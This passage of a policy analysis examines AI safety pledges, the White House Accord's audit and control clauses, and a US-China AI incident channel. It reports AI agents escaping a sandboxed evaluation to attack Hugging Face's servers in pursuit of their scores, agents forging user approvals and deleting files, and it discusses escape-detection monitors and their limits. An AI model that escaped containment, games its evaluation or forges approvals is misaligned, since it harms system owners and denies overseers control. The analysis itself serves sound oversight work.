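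The framework excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Axios, it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The exclusion is odd because a developer can still fix a closed model after launch, but can fix every copy of an open model only before release. A developer could also give testers an open-weight model before publishing it as easily as a closed one. The announced descriptions of the centre's own agreements contain no such exclusion, so a company could still arrange to have an open-weight model tested under one of them.

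Developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. Nolan found that some people expected it to spare open-weight companies a delay and let them catch up. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. Both could be true, because a bank might care a lot about a federal review while a small software firm might care only about the price.

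Chinese developers are outside the framework because it relies on companies wanting good relations with Washington, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, so the framework would not cover them even if their developers volunteered. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the arrangement could give Chinese open-source companies a boost that the administration probably didn't intend.

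The government can still test a Chinese model once its parameters are public. CAISI, whose mandate includes looking for hidden back doors in foreign systems, assessed GLM-5.2 after Zhipu released it on 16 June 2026. Anyone could download the model by then, so the assessment could warn users but couldn't prevent the release. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, including an advisory against their use and the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence. A bill that Gottheimer introduced in October 2026 would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices but not restrict their use elsewhere.

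## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Government testing before release can show what a model can do, but the developer still has to control the model during training, in internal use and after launch. The White House has twice obtained promises from companies about that work, under President Biden in 2023 and President Trump in September 2026.

### How the 2023 line moves

The July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the White House changed the comparison when eight more companies joined in September, so that the commitments applied to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". Apple became the sixteenth signatory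 in July 2024.

"Current" in the July wording is ambiguous in the same way as "today's" in the Bletchley Declaration. The named models could set a fixed threshold or only illustrate one that rises as the industry advances.

The September wording compares each company's models only with its own other models. It also refers to models the company has "produced", while the July text gave "currently released" models as its examples. A company with a stronger unreleased model could therefore argue that the one it is about to sell falls below the threshold.

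Suppose a single score could measure a model's overall power, and the best models of July 2023 scored 50. Some years later, company A has the industry's most powerful model, which scores 90, and company B's best model scores 60. The table shows which new releases the commitments would cover.

| New release | July wording, fixed line (50) | July wording, moving line (90) | September wording |
|---|---|---|---|
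| A's new flagship, 95 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A's cheaper model, 85 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered (A's best is 90) |
| B's new flagship, 70 | Covered | Not covered | Covered (B's best is 60) |

Company A's cheaper model is far more powerful than any model company B has built, yet only the fixed threshold covers it. Under the September wording, company B at least can't escape its promises just because a rival is ahead.

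### What the compliance study found

The 2025 study avoided this problem by scoring each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. The research team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published about itself. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest.

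The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. The researchers suspected that the early signatories' existing business practices already fitted the commitments better, so the gap doesn't show that signing changed anyone's behaviour.

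Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps promote them. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies without audio or image models got full marks. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

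A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, but the company might have kept it without publicising it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

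The study recommended that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept its promise, suit each company's role in the industry, and let the public check the results. It suggested, for example, a public report six months after signing.

### The Accord's four layers

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promises to set up:

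1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. (Alignment means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer wants.)
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
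4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. The Accord may outlast the 2023 commitments, which were to apply only until regulation covered the same issues. Its signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law, and say they are committed to the steps whether or not the law requires them.

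None of the four layers requires a company to stop training a model, withhold it or publish an auditor's findings. In Seoul, companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their own thresholds. The Accord has no thresholds, and although it requires companies to fix problems, they could keep selling a model while they do so.

### Which models the controls cover

The Accord doesn't define "frontier models". On a lenient reading, a company has only one frontier model at a time, its flagship, and could leave cheaper models, specialised versions and research prototypes out of its controls. OpenAI made a similar argument when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

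On a strict reading, the term covers every general-purpose model near the highest capability of its time, whether or not it has been released. The company would have to monitor a prototype from the start of training and keep checking a version it had adapted for biologists.

The text supports the strict reading on timing because the internal controls must operate "during training and deployment", so a company that waited until launch to set them up would break its promise. The layers also refer to a company's "models" without the word "frontier", which appears in the subtitle and the introductory wording.

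The Accord's requirements are less clear for a signatory that trails the leaders. Nvidia is best known for its chips but also publishes models. If none of those models is at the frontier, Nvidia could say that it has nothing to audit, but its signature would then commit it to very little.

### What makes an auditor independent

The Accord describes both the auditor and the board committee as "independent" but doesn't define the term for either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text doesn't establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines.

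A company that took the lenient view could hire any firm it didn't own, decide which controls the firm would see, and keep the report private. Under a strict reading, it would have to hire a firm that had no other significant business with it and could afford to lose the contract. The firm would also choose what to examine and report directly to the board committee, so that managers couldn't soften the findings first.

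The EU Code of Practice's definition of an independent evaluator comes close to the strict reading. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI accepted that definition when they signed the Code's safety chapter. It doesn't govern the Accord, but these four developers would find it awkward to explain why they treated a firm as independent under the Accord when it didn't meet the Code's definition.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the deal, which she frames as the question of who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance services and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may provide them. The question is still a good one, because the buyer of an audit has little basis for trusting it if nobody accredits the auditor.

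The words "or evaluator" also give companies some choice. An auditor normally checks a company's procedures against a set of criteria, while an AI evaluator usually tests what a model can do. But a capability test alone wouldn't satisfy the Accord, because the outsider has to assess whether the company's controls work.

A lenient reading would exclude only the company's employees from the board committee, while a strict one would also exclude large investors, major customers and close associates of the founder. Even the strict reading might not be enough at a company whose founder controls most of the votes, because a director who objects to a release could lose their seat.

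### Controls that work "as intended"

The internal team and the external auditor must both check whether the controls are "operating as intended". The Accord does not specify whether this means that a control does what the company designed it to do or that it achieves its purpose under the Accord.

Suppose a company designs an alarm to catch 95% of attempts by AI agents to leave their test environment. In one month the agents make 2,000 attempts, and the alarm catches 1,900. An auditor who took the lenient view would confirm the 95% figure and report that the alarm works. On the strict view, the auditor would ask whether 95% is good enough, what happened in the 100 attempts the alarm missed, and whether the agents have ways out that it doesn't watch.

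Financial auditors distinguish between the design of a control and its operation. The Accord's phrase sounds more like operation, so the lenient reading is probably the more natural one. But under that reading, a company can make its audit easier by designing weaker controls. An alarm designed to catch only half of all attempts would pass with 1,000 misses.

Two arguments support the strict reading. The controls have to be "robust", which gives an auditor some basis for criticising a weak design. The signatories also expect the four layers to give the public confidence that the technology itself works as intended, and an auditor who never questioned the design could do little to provide that confidence.

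### Access in "unintended ways"

Under the Accord, the internal controls must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The clause followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. It does not specify whose intention counts. Hindustan Times paraphrases it as saying that models should not access systems "unintentionally", which would suggest that deliberate break-ins are allowed, though nobody can have meant that.

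A lenient reader might say that access is "unintended" if neither the developer nor the user wanted it. The attack on Hugging Face would count, because OpenAI did not want its agents to leave the test. A break-in at a hospital would not count if a customer deliberately used a model to carry it out, because the customer intended the access. The developer's main task would be to contain its own agents and stop customers' agents from exceeding their instructions.

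On a strict reading, access is unintended unless the owner of the system has permitted it. The hospital case would then violate the clause, and the company would have to look for and block customers' hacking attempts. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor what people do with their copies, so it would have to rely on safeguards that are hard to remove. The strict reading still allows security work such as a bank hiring a firm to test its network with an AI model.

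The strict reading fits the Accord's purpose better, because the companies say they want to build trust with "customers and the public", and a hospital is unlikely to care whether the idea came from the model or its user.

The grammar suggests that "ensure" describes the aim of a company's controls rather than a guarantee, because companies promise to "implement robust internal controls". On this reading, a company with robust controls complies even when they fail, whereas under a guarantee a single break-in would violate the Accord. But a company whose models repeatedly broke out by the same route would struggle to call its controls robust.

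### The new name and its definition

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump issued on the day the accord was signed, renamed AI "Super Intelligence". It covers federal agencies' communications, websites and policy documents, which now use "SI" as the short form. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or presidential actions, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". The administration also uses the new name for its talks with China about AI.

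For now, the order defines super intelligence the same way federal law defines artificial intelligence, in a provision reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. That definition covers machine-based systems that, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A program that recommends films therefore counts as super intelligence under the order, although the term normally refers to AI far beyond human ability.

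Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislative language for a federal definition that reflects the capabilities of today's most advanced systems. The adviser must also assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, but the adviser may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to submit the proposal to the president, not to publish it. Even if he did, the borrowed definition stays in force until Congress or the president replaces it.

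A new definition would have little direct effect on the Accord because the order governs how the executive branch uses the term, and the companies' promises concern their frontier models. "Super Intelligence" appears in the Accord's title but not in the quoted clauses.

If Congress turned the Accord into law and required an external auditor for every developer of "super intelligence", as the order now defines it, the requirement would apply to the film-recommendation company. A narrower definition based on advanced capabilities might cover only the largest developers, but Congress would have to set the threshold itself because the Accord doesn't include one.

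### The December deadlines

On 3 December 2026, officials from the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories to discuss how to carry out the Accord. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that Trump announced the task force in October under Jay Clayton, the head of the US intelligence community. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted its charter by the middle of that month.

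The Accord gave no dates for its four layers. The White House announced some dates after the meeting, in a statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The table compares the wording of the Accord and the statement.

| Subject | Accord, September | Statement, December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work | "form an internal team" by 31 December 2026 |
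| Outside check | "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls | "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December |
| Internal controls | "implement robust internal controls" | Announce a plan by 31 December; have "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027 |
| Behaviour to prevent | Hacking, or access in "unintended ways" | Access in "unexpected ways" |
| Board | Designate an independent committee to oversee the controls | "will aim to have" the committee meet by 31 January to review compliance |

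The auditor's task became wider. In September the outside auditor was to check the company's controls, but "monitor model safety" suggests watching the models themselves, perhaps continuously. On a strict reading, the auditor would have regular access to models and test results. The wider task could weaken the audit, because a firm that monitors models for a developer becomes one of the developer's controls and would then be auditing its own work.

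At the same time, the description of the auditor became looser. The December wording uses "external" but not "independent", so a consultant who had helped design the controls would qualify. Hiring such a consultant would meet the deadline but arguably break the Accord, because the September text still requires independence. A company could also meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had examined anything.

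"Robust" controls became "minimum internal standards for internal controls". It is unclear whether all the companies share one minimum, as that word suggests, or each company sets its own, as "internal" suggests. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, describes them as minimum standards for AI oversight, which a reader could easily take for an industry-wide rule. If each company does set its own, the term is self-defined, like "intolerable" in the Seoul commitments.

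The change from "unintended" to "unexpected" may excuse a known fault. If a developer learns in testing that its agent tries to enter a forbidden system in 3% of runs, the next attempt is still unintended but hardly unexpected. The December text as quoted also refers to monitoring the "alignment" of models but not their capabilities. A model that obeys its developer perfectly is well aligned, but it is still dangerous if it can explain how to make a nerve agent. Whoever drafted the statement may have been paraphrasing, in which case the September wording is the better guide.

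The December text softens the board's duty, because the company says only that it "will aim to" hold a meeting. But the text also gives the committee the new job of reviewing whether the company has complied with the Accord as a whole.

Oddly, companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. If a company uses all the time allowed, its auditor will have worked for at most 31 days when the board committee reviews compliance. According to TNOnline's *EUA*, the companies stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing internal controls, which suggests that adequate ones don't exist yet.

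The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Unless the membership has changed since the end of 2024, some of them, including Nvidia and xAI, do not belong to it. The Forum had six members at that time, including Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed the Accord.

### Who signed, and who only came to lunch

Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders on the day of the signing. The six who signed were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Others attended but did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir.

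| Developer | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed; SpaceX attended the December meeting |
| Microsoft | Signed | Chief executive attended but did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Founder attended; the company has not signed |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu | Did not sign | Have not signed |

Microsoft didn't sign the Accord, but it seems willing to make safety promises in general. It agreed to pre-release testing by the US government in May, and in December it signed ten British principles for responsible development, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Microsoft may have objected to something in the Accord's text, or the White House may have wanted only certain companies. Either way, the Accord doesn't require Microsoft to hire an auditor.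 If Microsoft sells a signatory's model to its own customers, the Accord covers the signatory's controls but not the ones Microsoft adds.

Musk signed the Accord for xAI, but the White House listed SpaceX, his rocket company, among the participants in December, and TNOnline calls the participant "SpaceXSI". xAI has become part of SpaceX, and the Accord has no rule about mergers or successors.

Under ordinary company law, the answer would depend on the form of the deal. If one company absorbs another completely, it normally takes over the other's contracts. If it only buys the shares, the acquired company remains a separate legal person and keeps its own obligations, which don't bind the parent. These rules apply to contracts, so they don't settle who has to keep a voluntary promise.

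On a lenient reading, the Accord covers only the former xAI business, so SpaceX could train a new model in another division without an auditor. On a strict reading, it covers every frontier model in the combined group, and a signatory can't avoid its commitments by moving its researchers to a sister company.

The strict reading is better supported here because the White House presented SpaceX as a signatory, and SpaceX sent representatives to a meeting that set deadlines for signatories. If SpaceX now told customers that it follows the Accord, the FTC could treat that as the company's own claim, regardless of who signed in September.

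The merger also affects where the board committee would sit. A subsidiary's board may consist entirely of the parent's employees, so a committee there could hardly be independent. The committee would have to sit at SpaceX, whose directors have authority over the whole group. Google has a milder version of this problem, because it is a subsidiary of Alphabet and the outside directors sit on Alphabet's board.

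### Whether a flexible pledge is good enough

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", though a constitution usually has courts to enforce it. The better argument for the Accord is that nobody yet knows how to audit an AI company's safety controls well. A law passed in September would have had to specify methods that auditors are still developing, and Congress might have taken years to correct them. The signatories can revise their standards at the next meeting. They went from a one-page text to a set of dates in 65 days, much faster than most legislation.

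The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as a matter of principle as well as speed. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this preference. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the Accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

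The dates also make the pledge easier to enforce than it looks. Whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December is a question of fact, unlike whether something is "robust". If a company falsely claimed to have hired one, it would be making the kind of express, falsifiable statement that the FTC has pursued before.

The main evidence against a flexible pledge is the patchy public record of compliance with the 2023 commitments. Some of those commitments also made little sense for signatories that mostly didn't build models. The Accord avoids that problem because all six of its signatories build models, but it repeats the more serious faults of not specifying what evidence would show compliance and not requiring any public report.

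Critics could also object that the Accord gives the government a reason not to legislate. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the Accord to mean that the United States will stick to self-regulation. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported around the same time, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI. The argument in Congress has continued, however, with Gottheimer and Lawler introducing their bill for mandatory government reviews six weeks after the signing.

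Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of the flexibility. Auditors are still learning what works, which is a good reason to leave testing methods open. It isn't a reason to withhold the auditor's name, the list of controls it examined or the number of serious failures it found. A company could usually publish all three without helping an attacker. Under the Accord as signed, a company could receive a damning report, pass it to its board committee and keep selling the model without telling its customers while engineers worked on a fix.

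## The US-China agreement on AI incidents

The American and Chinese governments announced a channel for communicating about AI "incidents", but neither has published a definition of an incident or promised to report any particular event. Incidents might include models hacking into other people's systems. Four days after the announcement, the six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to stop their models from doing this.

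### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and they seem to have had different aims. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as part of stabilising the whole relationship, much like earlier climate dialogues, while the United States saw them as a specialised matter of national security and technology.

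In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 summit, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The statement did not specify what "human control" requires or where the "decision" begins. Suppose an AI system analyses radar and satellite data, detects what appear to be incoming missiles and recommends a launch. The president has six minutes to decide, and approves. On a lenient reading, this counts as human control because the president gave the order. A strict reading would also require enough time and independent information to reject the recommendation, and the president had neither. The statement included no method for checking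 compliance under either reading. It also covered only nuclear weapons, so it did not apply to an autonomous drone with conventional explosives.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. Before the first session, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to seek agreement on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The two governments' summaries of the September summit do not define a frontier AI model.

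### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Late on the evening of the 25th, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the State Council, China's cabinet, also published the ministry's wording on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese passages together.

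| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The last row reflects a disagreement about whether both leaders adopted the new name. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which closely follows the fact sheet, also reports that they did. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to call the technology artificial intelligence.

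For now, the difference in names doesn't affect what either government must report, because neither text requires them to report anything. Both refer only to a "communication channel". Even if they did require reporting, the two names would cover the same systems, because Trump's order of 29 September defines super intelligence exactly as federal law defines artificial intelligence.

The names could matter if the United States adopts a narrower definition. Suppose "SI" meant only the most capable models, and an ordinary image-recognition program made an American patrol fire on a Chinese fishing boat. China would call that an AI incident, but American officials could reply that no super intelligence was involved. The rules for interpreting treaties written in two languages wouldn't settle the argument, because the governments have published separate summaries and no common text.

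The term "incident" is the more serious problem. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which uses *shijian*, a general word for an event or incident, rather than *shigu*, a narrower word for an accident. *Shijian* could cover a near miss, but the word choice doesn't show that the governments meant to include one.

Press accounts of the preparatory talks suggest a high threshold for notification. The two sides had considered notifying each other of AI incidents that reached the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Huxiu's commentary, drawing on American reports, lists examples such as an AI system causing destruction outside human control, an attack on critical facilities or a link to nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The published texts include neither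 the threshold nor these examples. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

According to a Huxiu commentary, the central issue is who decides whether an event is serious enough to count. China insists on reciprocity, and the commentary argues that China fears an arrangement in which the United States alone writes the definition. Washington could then demand an explanation whenever a Chinese model misbehaved, while treating similar American cases as private business. The United States would have the same reason to reject a Chinese definition.

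### What officials have said since

Item 7 of China's own list includes the channel, and the Ministry of Commerce confirmed it again on 28 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Some early reports had suggested that China accepted the dialogue but not the channel. Huxiu took that view, noting that the foreign ministry had referred a question about the hotline to other authorities and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the idea was still at the concept stage. The Ministry of Commerce also said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the dialogue under the existing trade consultations and had already held a first session.

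In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct line for each government to alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. This goes further than the September texts because "alert" suggests that a government should volunteer information. It also narrows the subject, since neither text included the word "serious". Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a "misunderstanding between our two systems".

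Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", according to an account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in Global Times (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides also promised to cooperate more on AI. Neither report mentions "guardrails", a definition of an incident or a working hotline.

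The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), he told NBC after the meeting that it was good to have at least minimum guardrails and that "we didn't get into the definition". The article identifies the undefined term as superintelligence in its summary but as "minimum" in its main text. It also converts dollar figures into yen, so it may be a translation from Japanese, and Trump's exact words are uncertain.

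A similar phrase is better documented. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, quotes Trump at the White House on 20 November as saying that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would be or when the governments would negotiate them. Trump therefore claimed an agreement on guardrails, but the Chinese accounts confirm only the general aim of keeping AI safe and under human control.

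On the same day, Bessent told CNBC more specifically that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China agrees, this is much wider than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

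The two parts of Bessent's description have different scopes. A missile-defence system that picks its own targets makes military decisions, so the first part would require a human to take part each time it fires. Under the second part, the system could act alone as long as shooting down a missile isn't a "major" action. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an officer who switches the system on in the morning is in some sense involved in everything it does that day. Xi's reported remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention military decisions.

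### What developers must report at home

The agreement binds no developers. It does not require OpenAI to report an incident to the Chinese government, or DeepSeek to report one to the US government. Each government would have to learn about an incident from its own sources and then decide whether to tell the other, so communication between them depends on each country's domestic reporting rules.

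Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading developers in both countries don't currently provide the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord contains no duty to notify a regulator. The administration's new AI task force is working on ways to report breaches and attacks, but it is not a regulator, so another body would have to make such reporting compulsory.

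State law partly fills the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's line for systemic risk. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers four kinds of event:

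- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

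New York's RAISE Act follows the California law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports under these laws go to a state, which has no part in the agreement with China. California may forward its reports to the federal government but doesn't have to.

China has more national rules. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. Rules from 2023 also require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to report illegal content and illegal uses they discover. Lee and Hedlin add that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control.

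These duties may still miss the incidents that matter most to Washington. The cybersecurity rules focus on harm to an operator's own networks. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped and broke into a company abroad without disrupting the developer's network, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report under those rules, although the authorities have many other ways to demand an explanation.

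Lee and Hedlin see different weaknesses in the two countries. The US testing centre has the specialists but a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has wide authority over technology companies but spreads it across several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of China's best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or internal records.

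| Developer | Is its home government a party? | Main reporting duties at home |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon | Yes, the United States | State laws, if the company has trained a model above their thresholds |
| Mistral | No | The EU's AI Act |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu | Yes, China | National rules on cybersecurity and generative AI |

On 8 September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, of copying the abilities of American models. According to Huxiu, none of the six had commented publicly on the new dialogue by the end of that month. But Lee and Hedlin describe an early framework by Zhipu and Concordia that could help. It rates models green if they are safe to publish in full, yellow if they need a staged release or restricted access, and red if they must stay unreleased until a review. The framework covers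 releases rather than incidents, but a company that had already classified its models would find it easier to explain how serious an escape was.

### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face predates the agreement but is a good test of it. OpenAI was running agents in a cyber evaluation that was supposed to isolate them. According to METR's August investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers. Huxiu reports that the agents obtained private data. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

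OpenAI's technical report on the attack dates it to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

In a second case, according to a CNN report retold by Huxiu, an American military analyst used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation before a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter, so CNN's four sources are the only basis for the account.

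Three possible definitions of an incident give different results:

| An incident is an event in which... | Hugging Face attack | Cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| an AI system causes serious damage | Doubtful: private data taken, but no reported deaths or injuries | No, because the operation stopped in time |
| people lose control of an AI system | Yes | No, because people chose to act on a false report |
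| an AI system affects the other country | Only if it harmed Chinese users or their data | Yes, if near misses count |

The damage test is the easiest to apply, and governments already use it for other disasters. But it is met only after damage has occurred, and the purpose of a warning is often to prevent that damage. The test also needs a threshold, and if that were $1 billion, as in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, the theft of data from a single platform would probably fall well below it.

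Defining an incident as a loss of control would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, but without a minimum level of severity it would produce more reports than the channel could handle. Huxiu cites a British count of 306 incidents of AI acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Many involved an agent forging a user's approval or deleting files without permission. A workable definition might cover only cases in which a model escapes a restricted environment and reaches someone else's system. Governments may resist even that, because a detailed report would reveal what their best unreleased models can do.

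The cross-border test best fits Bessent's aim of preventing misunderstandings. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American, so the attack would look like a domestic matter unless it reached foreign data. Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face, and China would have had good reason to want a warning if the agents had taken private files from one of their accounts. The agents could just as easily have attacked a platform in Shanghai. A test that requires foreign victims would treat that attack differently from the one on Hugging Face, although the failure in OpenAI's laboratory would have been the same.

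If the attack was notifiable, the United States should have been the one to call. The victim's government can usually see the damage, but the developer's government is better placed to learn the cause. The published texts don't assign the duty to either.

The reporting deadline depends on whether it is counted from the start of the attack or from its discovery. A deadline of 24 hours from the start would have expired on 12 July, eight days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Counting from that discovery is more realistic. If the domestic rules had applied to the attack, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. The federal government might have learned of the attack even later, because neither state law guarantees that it would receive the report.

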